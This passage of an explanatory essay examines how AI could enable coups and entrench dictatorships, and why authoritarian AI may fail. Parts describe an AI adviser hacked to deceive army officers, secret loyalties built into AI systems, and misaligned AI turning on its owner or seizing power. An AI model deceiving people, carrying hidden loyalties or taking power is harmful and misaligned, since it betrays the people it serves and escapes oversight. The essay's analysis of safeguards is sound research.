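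Robot soldiers would not have waited to see what the other robots did, so the plotters would not have had that doubt. Copies of the same AI system would probably all obey or all refuse, so a ruler with ten thousand of them would risk losing them all at once. AI could also help deceive the humans who remained. Davidson and his co-authors imagine a few plotters hacking an AI adviser that most of an army's officers rely on, and using it to tell all those officers at once that the coup has the army's support.

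Orbach doubts that control of information can decide so much. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a major television station and announced their victory, as Singh would have advised. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then addressed the country through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Orbach also thinks Singh underrates conviction. In Japan in 1936, some senior officers were ready to side with a revolt in Tokyo until the emperor, whom they considered divine, ordered the army to crush it. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that one of Singh's cases ended when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters.

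If Singh is entirely right, most soldiers are a weak safeguard even without AI, because they will follow whoever seems to be winning. The case that AI would remove an important check on rulers is stronger if Orbach is right that some soldiers act on principle.

### Seoul, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law after a long standoff with the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly. His decree banned all political activity, including meetings of the Assembly. A special counsel later concluded that he had been preparing since at least October 2023, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law*. Nobody stopped the plan during those 14 months, but it collapsed about six hours after he declared martial law.

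Soldiers slowed the imposition of martial law in South Korea. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) describes how a colonel in the Capital Defense Command refused three times to let helicopters carrying special forces into Seoul's airspace, because their mission was unclear to him. His refusals delayed them by more than 40 minutes. The commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade kept the live ammunition in his own possession and told his men to avoid contact with civilians. Field commanders had received only broad orders such as "occupy the National Assembly", without rules on when to use force.

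Meanwhile, hundreds of citizens gathered outside the Assembly. The Independent's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025) reports that the national police chief had sent hundreds of officers to keep lawmakers out. Enough lawmakers broke through the soldiers and police to hold a vote, and they rejected martial law 190 to 0. Yoon's cabinet lifted it at about 4.30 a.m.

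The constitution gave the Assembly the right to demand this, but in 1952 an earlier president had ignored a similar resolution. ICONnect Blog's *Testing Democratic Resilience* attributes the different outcome in 2024 to how citizens, soldiers, police and officials responded. Most of the soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly, and a few actively resisted.

Automation could have replaced several of the people who got in Yoon's way. An automated air-traffic system might have let the helicopters in at once. Robot troops would have had no brigade commander to hold back their ammunition, and they might have kept the lawmakers out of the building. AI could not have replaced the lawmakers or changed their votes, but the vote would have had less effect if the forces outside had kept obeying the president. The crowd would probably have had less effect too, since it held the soldiers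 back partly through their reluctance to hurt anyone.

The case is an imperfect test, though, because Yoon's orders were so vague that machines might also have needed better ones, and a better-planned coup with the same soldiers might have succeeded. It is also unclear whether South Korean democracy would have ended if he had succeeded. According to Dutch Caribbean News (2026), the court that convicted him found that he meant to paralyse the Assembly for a considerable time, but rejected the prosecutor's claim that he planned a long-term dictatorship. Still, a handful of reluctant officers gave the lawmakers enough time to meet, and an automated force would have had no such officers, though someone could have designed it to refuse such orders.

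### A few owners instead of one ruler

AI might also leave power with several company heads or officials, none of whom could rule without the others. Venice's ruling families kept one another in check for five centuries, and perhaps AI owners could do the same.

Selectorate theory gives some reason to doubt it. If there are five owners and any three can run the country, *W*/*S* is 60%. An owner who deserts one alliance has a good chance of a place in the next, so none has much reason to be loyal. Aristotle made a similar point in a passage that Svolik quotes, where he says that oligarchs can fall out among themselves as well as with the people.

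A balance between owners would also require them to stay roughly equal, which is hard when the technology is advancing quickly. Suppose all five start with equal AI capacity, and one owner's doubles every three months while each of the others' doubles every four. After two years, the leader's capacity has grown 256-fold and the others' 64-fold, so he is as strong as the other four combined. The others would do best to act before then, but they would have to notice in time. Svolik argues that dictators and their allies are less likely to fight each other when they meet regularly under formal rules, because each can see whether the others are keeping their agreement. But AI owners could hide the strength of their systems, or build secret loyalties into systems that the others used.

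They might get around this by letting each other's auditors inspect everything, and an oligarchy that managed this could be stable. Without such an arrangement, I expect an oligarchy of AI owners to be less stable than a single ruler with the same technology. If the oligarchy fell, one of the owners would most likely take over as dictator, so the country would be no closer to democracy.

### Doubts about the scenario

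The evidence about small forces is weaker than it looks. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power because the rest of the army stood aside, which Singh explains by its expectation that the coup would succeed. Human officers might not stand aside for a company head whose drones had surrounded the capital. A plotter whose machines made up a tenth of the country's forces would have to persuade or defeat the other nine tenths. Such a coup is therefore much more plausible once an army is mostly automated, and armies have good reasons to automate cautiously. Davidson and his co-authors reply that fear of falling behind a rival would push armies to hurry.

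Recruiting the last few accomplices might also be harder than before. Dictators have always struggled to convince allies that they will keep their promises, and an ally who helps to install a ruler with a loyal AI workforce can see that the ruler will soon have no use for him. Davidson and his co-authors themselves expect that such a ruler could replace even his closest supporters. Anyone who understood this would have a strong reason to refuse to help, or to report the plot. The plotter could best avoid this problem by acting without accomplices, but that would require more capable AI.

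A ruler who replaced people with AI would also have to trust the AI. In a discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that anyone who tried this would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to seize power, since he could not easily use humans to control them at the same time. Davidson and his co-authors accept that a coup might succeed only for the AI to turn on its owner later. That possibility should deter a careful plotter, but it would do little to protect the country from a careless one.

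### Safeguards

Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups or secret loyalties. Outside auditors would get access to the training data and the models' inner workings to check for secret loyalties. Security measures would have to apply even to the head of the company. For example, several people would have to approve before anyone could use a model without its usual restrictions.

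The proposals for armies are meant to restore the need for many people's consent. Different officers would command different groups of robots, or several officers would have to approve a large operation. Governments would buy from several suppliers whose systems came from separate AI projects, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems could not spread through the whole force. More tentative suggestions are that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, and that humans should have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

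A rule that AI must obey the law would have been hard to apply in Seoul. South Korean presidents can declare martial law in some circumstances, and Yoon insisted that he had done so properly. *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* (Hong, 2025) recounts that the Constitutional Court unanimously rejected this claim, but only 111 days after the Assembly impeached him. A robot at the Assembly's gate would have had to decide within minutes. A narrower rule, such as never preventing a legislature from meeting, would have been much easier to follow, though a plotter could look for ways around it.

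Sharing powerful AI widely would stop one group from monopolising it, but could give dangerous tools to terrorists or hostile states. Davidson and his co-authors would therefore release most capabilities to the public, and share the most dangerous ones only with auditors, several branches of government and others who could watch how they are used. They also advise against merging AI development into one national project unless other risks make it necessary, because nobody outside such a project would be skilled enough to check it.

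A determined leader could dismantle many of these safeguards on his way to power. The authors answer that most people who seize power are probably opportunists, so it helps to prevent the opportunity. This seems right for a company head who finds himself with an obedient workforce, but less so for a president who has spent a year preparing.

In April 2025 the authors judged existing protections inadequate because companies' restrictions on their models were too easy to get around and no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. Since then, the older safeguards, which work by punishing people, are the ones that have faced a real test. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and an appeals court is due to rule in January 2027. The commander of a special forces group that entered the Assembly received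 12 years at his first trial in August 2026, according to Financial News' *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission Group commander, sentenced to 12 years* (2026).

*South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence* (News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Supreme Court called the martial law declaration unconstitutional, but sent the former prime minister's case back to a lower court because his intentions were unclear. These rulings give military officers a good reason to refuse illegal orders in the future. The threat of prison would not deter robots, so in an automated army it would apply only to the few people who give the orders, and they would face prison only if they lost.

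## The view that an AI-enabled dictatorship could be permanent

A dictator with an obedient automated army would still grow old and share the world with countries he did not control. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks these two limits largely explain why the worst regimes of the twentieth century softened or fell. He gave this explanation in *What the Future Holds* (2005), in a summary of his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", which came out in 2008. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people return to fairly normal lives after Mao Zedong died. Nazi Germany lost a war before it faced a succession.

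The succession problem is the risk that a regime changes course or collapses when its leader dies or leaves office. Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime can last only if it solves this problem, and that foreign rivals make it hard to solve. The regime's future leaders have to learn what freer countries are doing, or their own country will fall dangerously behind. But when they see that people elsewhere are richer and happier, they stop believing in the system they are about to inherit. Exposure doesn't always have this effect, since Kim Jong Un kept his father's system after spending part of his schooldays in Switzerland.

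A regime could escape this dilemma if it no longer needed successors, or if no foreign countries were left to compare it with. Caplan therefore sees two great dangers: technology that solves the succession problem, and political movement towards world government.

In a 2008 post on the economics site Econlib, he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. A permanent dictatorship in a single country would not count. The estimate was not specifically about AI, which he listed in the same post among the horrors that didn't scare him.

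Caplan's conditional estimates, quoted by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, are more informative than the 5%. He puts the probability at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and at 25% if it falls to one. Cheap genetic screening for personality would change his estimate much less, to 3% if parents were free to choose how to use it and 10% if governments regulated it extensively. Caplan admits these are guesses, but they show that he worries mostly about political unification. He warns that exaggerated fears of other global catastrophes could become the excuse for it.

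### What happens when dictators die

Successions are less dangerous to autocracies than Caplan's examples suggest. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied all 79 autocratic leaders who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They concluded that such deaths, unlike most changes of leader, rarely open the way to a change of regime. According to their Good Authority article *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, 87% of the regimes were still in power a year after the death, and 76% were after five years. When leaders left in other ways, such as through coups, revolts or term limits, only 43% of regimes survived the first year. Even when a death brought down the regime, a new autocracy usually replaced it, so only about 4% of the deaths led to democracy within a year.

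Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute this to the interests of the officials the dictator leaves behind, who chose to support him and will lose their privileges if they fight among themselves. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the constitution gave power to the chairman of the Senate, but the prime minister took over and the political system carried on as before.

However, the comparison with coups and revolts makes a leader's death look safer for the regime than it is, because a revolt that removes a leader often also ends his regime. A fairer comparison is between the year after a death and an ordinary year. The two survival figures imply that regimes that survived the first year then ended at a rate of roughly 3% a year, so the 13% risk in the first year is about four times as high.

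This matters little over fifty years but a great deal over a thousand. The leaders who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, and at that rate a regime would go through about sixty successions in a millennium. If it faced a 13% risk of collapse at each one, it would have about a one in four chance of surviving ten successions and about a 1 in 4,000 chance of surviving sixty. Among regimes with strong parties or a politically active military, only 6% collapsed when the leader died. Even at that rate, about one in forty would survive sixty successions.

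Caplan's claim was also about how harshly a regime rules, and the evidence partly supports him. In *After Putin* (2022), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz examined non-monarchical autocracies between 1992 and 2019. They found that repression tends to ease in the five years after a leader departs, especially if he had ruled for at least twenty years and had concentrated power in himself. But such leaders also become more repressive towards the end of their rule, so some of the easing may be a return to normal. The easing also may not last, as when Brezhnev reversed much of Khrushchev's relaxation of Stalin's system. When long-ruling leaders who had concentrated power left at 65 or older, democracy followed in only 8% of cases.

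A dictator could try to protect his legacy by choosing an heir, but the heir may turn against him while he is still alive. Nursultan Nazarbayev had led Kazakhstan for 29 years when he handed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in 2019 and stayed on as chairman of the Security Council. During protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested some of Nazarbayev's allies, including the intelligence chief. Most autocrats avoid naming an heir because they fear being pushed aside like this.

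Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours assessment, suggests that a dictator could instead leave the state to an AI system, giving it control of the army and police and instructions to keep pursuing his goals. The dictator could keep the system switched off until he died, so it couldn't build a following. The people around him would still have to let it take over, unless machines already did the work that gave those people their power.

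A dictator might also avoid dying of old age. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg, who studies long-term risks to humanity, that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. The gain is presumably small because most dictators lose power before old age can kill them. It would be much larger if AI protected them from their rivals. An ageless dictator with a 10% chance of losing power each year would last ten years on average. If AI reduced that chance to 0.1%, he would last a thousand years on average, while a dictator who aged would die long before then.

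### Four reasons why regimes have ended

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a much more detailed case than Caplan does. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to create an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The institution could be a dictatorship, but also a religious order or a world parliament. They examine four things that have destabilised governments and argue that each could stop doing so.

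| Source of instability | Example | Why it might end |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | China changed course after Mao died | AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop humans from ageing |
| New technology that favours new values | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant power could absorb new inventions, and eventually there might be none left to make |
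| Coups and revolutions | Soviet officials removed Khrushchev | Loyal AI systems would replace the supporters who might desert, and everyone else would be too weak to rebel |

The argument assumes AGI, a solution to the alignment problem, and that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, either because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up or because it defeated them. Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that permanence would be feasible under these conditions. They say little about how likely anyone is to attempt it.

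They do argue that the alignment problem would be easier for a dominant institution than for today's AI companies. It would need AI only about as capable as humans, and with no competitors it could use slow and expensive methods to check its systems. This is plausible for an institution that is already dominant, but a ruler still fighting for dominance would need AI good enough to beat his rivals and would be tempted to skip the slow checks. If he did, he might lock in a flaw in the AI along with his goals.

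### Copying a ruler's goals

Written instructions are a poor way to control the distant future. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible what they would have thought about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and his co-authors think a ruler could instead store a mind able to answer new questions. This might be an emulation, a working software copy of a particular human brain, but more probably it would be an AI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the ruler. When the ruler's instructions were unclear, his successors (human or artificial) could start a fresh copy and ask it.

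The stored mind would be a very long string of digits, and hardware faults would occasionally corrupt some of them. Error correction deals with this by keeping several copies and going by what the majority of them contain. If each of three copies fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least two fail is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, this is about 3 in a million. Suppose this is the risk for one year, and a machine replaces any damaged copies at the end of each year.

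| Copies | Chance that a majority fails in a given year | Chance that this happens at least once in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically certain |
| 3 | about 3 in a million | about 95% |
| 5 | about 1 in 100 million | about 1% |
| 7 | about 35 in a trillion | about 0.004% |

Each extra pair of copies makes failure hundreds of times less likely, so a ruler could cheaply make the risk as small as he liked. Engineers also have codes that give the same protection with less storage than full copies need, and similar techniques protect calculations as well as stored data.

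All of this depends on the copies failing independently. A meteor that hits a building destroys every copy inside it, so the ruler would have to spread them around the world. Distance would not help against a fault that all the copies share. Suppose a design flaw has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of ruining every copy at once. The total annual risk with three copies is then about 13 in a million, and extra copies cannot bring it below 10 in a million. Even at 10 in a million, the chance of lasting a million years is less than 1 in 20,000.

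### Keeping the goals from drifting

An AI system that governs a country also has to learn, and learning might change its goals. People's values shift when they hear new arguments, and the same could happen to an AI system whose goals were not separate from the rest of its knowledge. Error correction would then preserve the changed goals.

Suppose a dictator orders his AI systems to keep the country true to its founding religion, and two centuries later its believers split over a new doctrine. Under the scheme in *AGI and Lock-in*, the government would start up many fresh copies of the stored mind and explain the dispute to each one differently, varying the order of the arguments. Copies that knew less would question those that knew more, and object if the others seemed to have abandoned a principle. If the copies still disagreed, the government could choose an option that was clearly not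 disastrous. For routine work, it could regularly reset its AI systems to a tested version. Other systems would supervise those that needed long experience, by watching what they did and, if possible, reading their internal workings.

A majority vote among the copies would remove random drift, but it would not correct an argument that persuaded every copy, just as it would not correct a shared design flaw. Finnveden and his co-authors accept this, and suggest that a sufficiently cautious institution could shield its systems from such arguments. It could train weaker AI systems to recognise them, forbid philosophy, or, in the extreme case, halt technological progress so that no new dilemmas came up.

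A regime that stopped all progress would soon fall behind any rival that did not. So a ruler can use this, the most reliable protection against drift, only if he has no serious rivals. Until he gets rid of them, he still faces Caplan's dilemma.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that long-lived minds would have stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but he says it "consistently rots". The comparison with cities is weak, because a city's population can't be restored to an earlier state, as a stored mind could be. His point about software is stronger, because programs usually stop working as a result of changes in the systems around them. To avoid this, a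 ruler would have to freeze or continually repair a great deal besides the stored mind.

Finnveden and his co-authors consider the arguments about storing information and defending a dominant institution solid. They are less sure of those about alignment and drift, because they cannot show that they have identified every cause of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

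### Guarding a dominant institution

A dominant institution could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered the people they watched. Finnveden and his co-authors consider assigning one system to every person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or nearly $90,000 a year for each person under constant observation. That is several times the world's average income. But the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and a 100-fold drop would bring the annual cost below $900 per person.

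They doubt that so much would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a power that could match it, and leaving for parts of space it did not control. It could let them complain freely, since its soldiers and officials would be machines that complaints would not sway.

Their main doubt about this part of the argument concerns computer security. A world government that ran everything on copies of the same software might lose everything to a single flaw, whereas one successful attack does limited damage when many governments and companies run their own systems.

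### Whether anyone could get far enough ahead

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expects technology to remove most causes of political change, including ageing and a government's inability to see what its people are doing. He makes an exception for competition between societies, because even a government with complete control of its own territory can still face attack from another. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he says he is "far from confident" in his reasoning about lock-in.

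In 2026, nobody is close to the dominance the argument depends on. Several American companies build models of broadly similar ability, and Chinese companies compete with them. Some developers release open models, which anyone can download and run, and these trail the best private models only by months. A government that tried to make its power permanent today would face rivals with much the same technology.

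The gap could still become decisive if AI automated research. Karnofsky thinks a lead of a few months might then be equivalent to several centuries of progress. To make three hundred years of progress in three months, research would have to go about 1,200 times as fast as it does now.

A much smaller acceleration could be enough for conquest. If military strength doubles every year, a country six months ahead is about 1.4 times as strong as its nearest rival. If strength doubles every month, the same lead makes the country 64 times as strong. The rival would reach the leader's present strength six months later, so the leader would have to disarm it or cut off its supply of chips before then. Either could be very dangerous if the rival has nuclear weapons, even with a 64-fold advantage.

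Hanson has long doubted that one AI system will suddenly leap ahead of the rest, and he thinks MacAskill's account of a takeover depends on such a leap. The present spread of AI is some evidence for Hanson's view. But this evidence is limited, because the best models may still be unreleased, and a country that copies a model still needs chips to run it and factories to build what it designs. The spread has also occurred while humans still direct most AI research. If AI took over that research, a follower would have to obtain new methods almost immediately to avoid falling further behind.

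Competition could also end without conquest. Karnofsky suggests that the major powers might agree to divide up the territory they could reach in space, or that settlements there might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. A dictatorship could then become permanent within its own borders while other societies remained free. Something similar might happen on Earth. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than seventy years without dominating other countries, and has passed power from father to son twice. But it has depended heavily on China, and a regime that needs a protector may not survive if the protector withdraws its support.

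### How likely it is

Clare's estimate in the 80,000 Hours assessment, about 0.3%, is the product of three guesses about roughly the next century. He gives a 25% chance that technology will make it possible for a ruler to entrench himself, a 25% chance that a leader or group will then try, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. He is very uncertain about all three guesses, and the last matters most. If he had given the attempt a 50% chance of success, his estimate would be about 3%.

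He makes the last number so low because a would-be permanent dictator would have to solve hard technical problems and anticipate every later change that might threaten his rule, and because the rest of the world would probably fight the dictator. The second reason holds only if people do resist, so it would be a mistake to relax because the estimate is low.

Caplan's 5%, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5% per century, which is close to Clare's figure. This agreement gives little reason to trust either estimate, because Caplan was estimating the chance of a totalitarian world government, while Clare also counts a regime that entrenches itself in one large country, and neither had data on anything similar.

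*AGI and Lock-in* gives one reason to think Clare's final hurdle might be lower than it looks. A ruler could make his regime safe for a few decades, use those decades to make it safe for a few centuries, and so on as the technology improved, without planning for a million years at the start. He would also have a selfish reason to begin. If AGI made wars and changes of power happen much faster, he might need unusual stability just to live out his natural lifespan. But at first his regime would have most of the weaknesses of any other dictatorship, and it would have to survive them long enough to reach the later stages.

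### Locking in democracy

The same methods could make democracy permanent. Finnveden and his co-authors include democratic decision-making among the goals that an AI system could preserve. They describe an institution that nobody could overthrow by force but that voters could still change, so future citizens could choose their own goals.

Someone would have to define democracy for the guardian systems, though. If a government postponed an election by a year because of a war, the systems would have to decide whether the delay was reasonable or the beginning of a dictatorship. If their definition was wrong, citizens might have no way to correct it. Hanson thinks the larger danger is the guardian itself, because a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations could bring about the lock-in that its supporters want to prevent.

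Karnofsky also argues that a society that keeps its options open may eventually slip into a lock-in it cannot undo. A democracy might therefore try to entrench as little as possible, perhaps only the rule that another free election must always follow, and leave everything else to its voters. Even this rule would take away voters' current power to elect someone who will abolish elections.

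## The view that dictatorships have weaknesses AI does not cure

Sceptics doubt that a dictator will be able to find out what threatens him or that his machines will do what he wants, and the argument that a dictatorship could become permanent depends on both. They think fear will keep distorting what he knows however good his technology becomes, and that AI systems may be no easier to control than generals.

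### What a feared ruler cannot find out

In August 1968 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu denounced the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia, and tens of thousands of people in Bucharest's Palace Square cheered him. In December 1989, four days before his death, he spoke in the same square to condemn unrest in the city of Timișoara, and the crowd jeered. Video of the speech shows how little he had expected this.

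*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes Ceaușescu as a victim of the dictator's dilemma, a problem that Ronald Wintrobe set out in a 1998 book on the political economy of dictatorship. The more people fear a ruler, the less they dare say anything that might displease him, so the less he can learn about what his subjects and officials really think. Wintrobe concluded that dictators have more reason to be afraid as they become more powerful.

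Gehlbach and colleagues accept that fear hides discontent, but they deny that it always makes a ruler less secure. In their model, a ruler sees a public sign of his popularity, such as a cheering crowd, and must then decide whether to deploy his security forces. Repression makes the cheers less informative. It also makes deployment cheaper, because the secret police are already on the payroll. Let *p* be the chance that the ruler is popular, as everyone judges it beforehand, and *q* the chance that people who dislike him will cheer anyway. After hearing cheers, the chance that he is popular is

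*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Suppose *p* is 40%, and his opponents will rebel if they see no troops and think there is more than a 30% chance he is unpopular. The other numbers in the table are also illustrative.

| Repression | Chance that a hostile crowd cheers (*q*) | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Cost of deploying forces, as a share of what power is worth to him | What happens after the cheers |
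|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 87% | 90% | He sends no troops, and nobody rebels |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 50% | He gambles and sends no troops; his opponents rebel, and he has a 43% chance of falling |
| Severe | 90% | 43% | 10% | He sends troops, and nobody rebels |

The severely repressive ruler knows least, but he is safe because he can act as if everyone hated him. The moderately repressive ruler is in the most danger. Gehlbach and colleagues find that he can benefit from holding elections with some real competition, which let people express a controlled amount of discontent and discourage his opponents when he wins.

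If the model is right, AI could protect a ruler without giving him any information about his subjects. If automated forces cut the cost of deployment in the middle row from 50% to 10%, he would deploy them every time instead of gambling. But the model assumes that deployed forces always stop a rebellion. Ceaușescu's army changed sides the day after his speech, so he needed obedience at least as much as information.

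### How a quiet country turns into a revolt

The economist Timur Kuran explained why revolts like Romania's can surprise even the people who take part in them. Many people under a repressive government only pretend to support it, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Protesting becomes safer as more people do it, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before he will join.

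Two hypothetical countries have ten people each. Nobody in either country will protest first, so both are quiet. Then one person in each country has a bad encounter with the police and decides to protest alone if necessary. His threshold, the number of other people who must be protesting before he joins, falls from 1 to 0.

| | Thresholds at the start | Protesters before the change | Protesters after it |
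|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Country B | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 1 |

In country A, the first protester brings out the second person, whose threshold is 1. Two protesters bring out the third, and so on until everyone is in the street. In country B, nobody is willing to join a single protester, so he stands alone. The only difference between the countries is that the second person's threshold is 1 in country A and 2 in country B. A secret opinion poll might find people equally unhappy in both.

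Kuran used this account to explain the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops would not rescue them, which made protest less dangerous. Each success also encouraged people in neighbouring countries. In the East German city of Leipzig, a few thousand people joined the weekly demonstrations in September. About 70,000 came on 9 October, when the security forces stood aside, and several hundred thousand were coming by early November. Gehlbach and colleagues cite Susanne Lohmann, who argues that East Germans understood how widespread discontent was only after they saw one another turn out.

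East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and even more informers in a country of 16 million. The Stasi knew a great deal about individuals, but to predict the revolt it would have needed to know their thresholds almost exactly. An error of one in a single person's threshold would have been enough to confuse country A with country B.

Kuran's account explains why revolts come as a surprise better than it shows that dictatorships are fragile. Nobody can observe thresholds directly, so it is easy to choose ones that fit a revolt after it has happened. The same pretence that makes a collapse sudden can keep an unpopular regime in place for decades, because people who would join a revolt never find one another. This is consistent with Pirker-Díaz and colleagues' finding that tightly controlled autocracies barely change for long periods and then change abruptly.

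The example also suggests that a ruler could do without a prediction. If the police remove the first protester in country A before anyone else sees him, no protest follows. A ruler with fast surveillance of what people do might therefore not need to know what they think, but the police would have to reach the first protester in time on every occasion.

### Models that learn from fearful speech

A ruler might instead use AI to read everything his subjects write and estimate their real opinions. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that this could make him more confident in his mistakes. In a democracy, voters and journalists supply some of the feedback that every government needs on its policies, and people harmed by a biased algorithm can complain in public. In an autocracy, the fear that silences critics also shapes the data, so the models will tend to reproduce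 what the leadership already believes.

Suppose a police force trains a model on its arrest records to find likely dissidents. If the police have mostly arrested members of one minority, the model will flag members of that minority, the police will arrest more of them, and the new records will seem to confirm the model's predictions. Real opponents in other groups will attract little attention.

Officials can also stop a good system from working. China built an online system for reporting diseases after the SARS epidemic of 2003. When a similar disease appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, Beijing could have learned about it early through this system, but local officials had careers to protect and did not use it. They punished Li Wenliang, a doctor who had reported the outbreak, and until important local political meetings had ended, they kept announcing that there were no new cases.

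*Spirals of Delusion* is mostly a theoretical argument, but some experimental evidence supports part of it. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained one version of a language program on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks, and another on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia that operates under Chinese censorship. The program learned which words tend to occur in similar contexts. The two versions associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action, as well as with Chinese historical figures and events. Baidu Baike is also much bigger, with over 27 million entries against 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia, according to *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024).

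Eddie Yang later tested whether repression makes AI worse at censorship. According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, using a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. This let him approximate the methods Chinese censors use. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that the AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises.

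The likely reason is that frightened people leave out what the censor needs to learn. If nobody dares to call for a governor's resignation in normal times, a model trained on posts from those times has few examples to learn from. In a crisis, people suddenly make such calls in many different ways, and the model performs worst when the government needs it most. Yang found that adding more data of the same kind barely helped, while adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users could write more freely, improved accuracy significantly.

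Foreign data do not fully solve the problem. Law (2026) points out in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that differ from the language of Chinese speakers abroad. In 2022, protesters against China's COVID-19 restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for a filter to detect. Platforms still rely on human reviewers to decide ambiguous cases.

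Yang's result is good evidence that repression damages training data, but weaker evidence that this damage endangers a regime. A censor that misses some forbidden posts may still delete enough to prevent a protest. Newer language models learn from far more varied text than Weibo posts, including histories of past revolts, which should help them recognise unfamiliar kinds of dissent. A government could also give its police a model trained on uncensored text and its citizens a censored one. However, censorship is easier than measuring public opinion, so the result may understate how badly AI would do at measuring it.

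A dictatorship that controlled the whole world would lose this remedy. It could keep an archive of free speech from before its victory, but the slang and grievances in it would become outdated, and there would be no free country to produce new examples. The regime's own subjects would therefore become harder to understand, even though it no longer faced foreign enemies.

### Watching what people do

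It is much harder for people to act consistently with a false opinion than to state one. A minister who praises the leader every day may be moving his savings abroad, and the bank's records will show it. Phone locations can reveal who meets whom, and people may be franker in private messages than in public posts. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, notes that a ruler needs credible information to manage threats from elites. Such data might help him most with those threats, because the elite is small enough to watch closely.

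Behavioural data could also get around officials who hide bad news. China's leaders hope that cameras and drones will show them events in the provinces directly. But the people who run the system still have careers to protect. In 2022, depositors in Henan province wanted to protest after a banking scandal. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts how local officials reportedly turned the depositors' COVID-19 health codes red, which stopped them from travelling.

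Citizens also adapt by leaving their phones at home, changing their routes or speaking in code. Private messages lose much of their value to the state once people know that it reads them. Law describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about a conversation between Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin on living to 150, but the message never arrived. Anyone who has this experience will probably write later private messages as if they were public.

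Hiding can itself attract attention, though. In a city where people pay for everything by phone, someone who regularly leaves his phone at home is unusual, and the police can look for unusual people. A ruler could therefore plausibly learn much more from behavioural data than from speech, but would still learn little about people's thresholds for joining a revolt. A person's behaviour on an ordinary day does not show what he would do if 10,000 people marched past his window, and he may not know himself. Revolts are also rare, so a model would have few examples to learn from.

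Anastasopoulos and Lian also think that because real opponents are rare, even an accurate system will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 is a genuine threat. In a city of a million people, it will correctly flag 99 of the 100 threats and wrongly flag 9,999 innocent people. A government that investigates everyone it flags wastes resources and angers the innocent, but one that sets a higher bar for suspicion misses more of its enemies. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between these errors, and argue that better AI cannot remove the trade-off.

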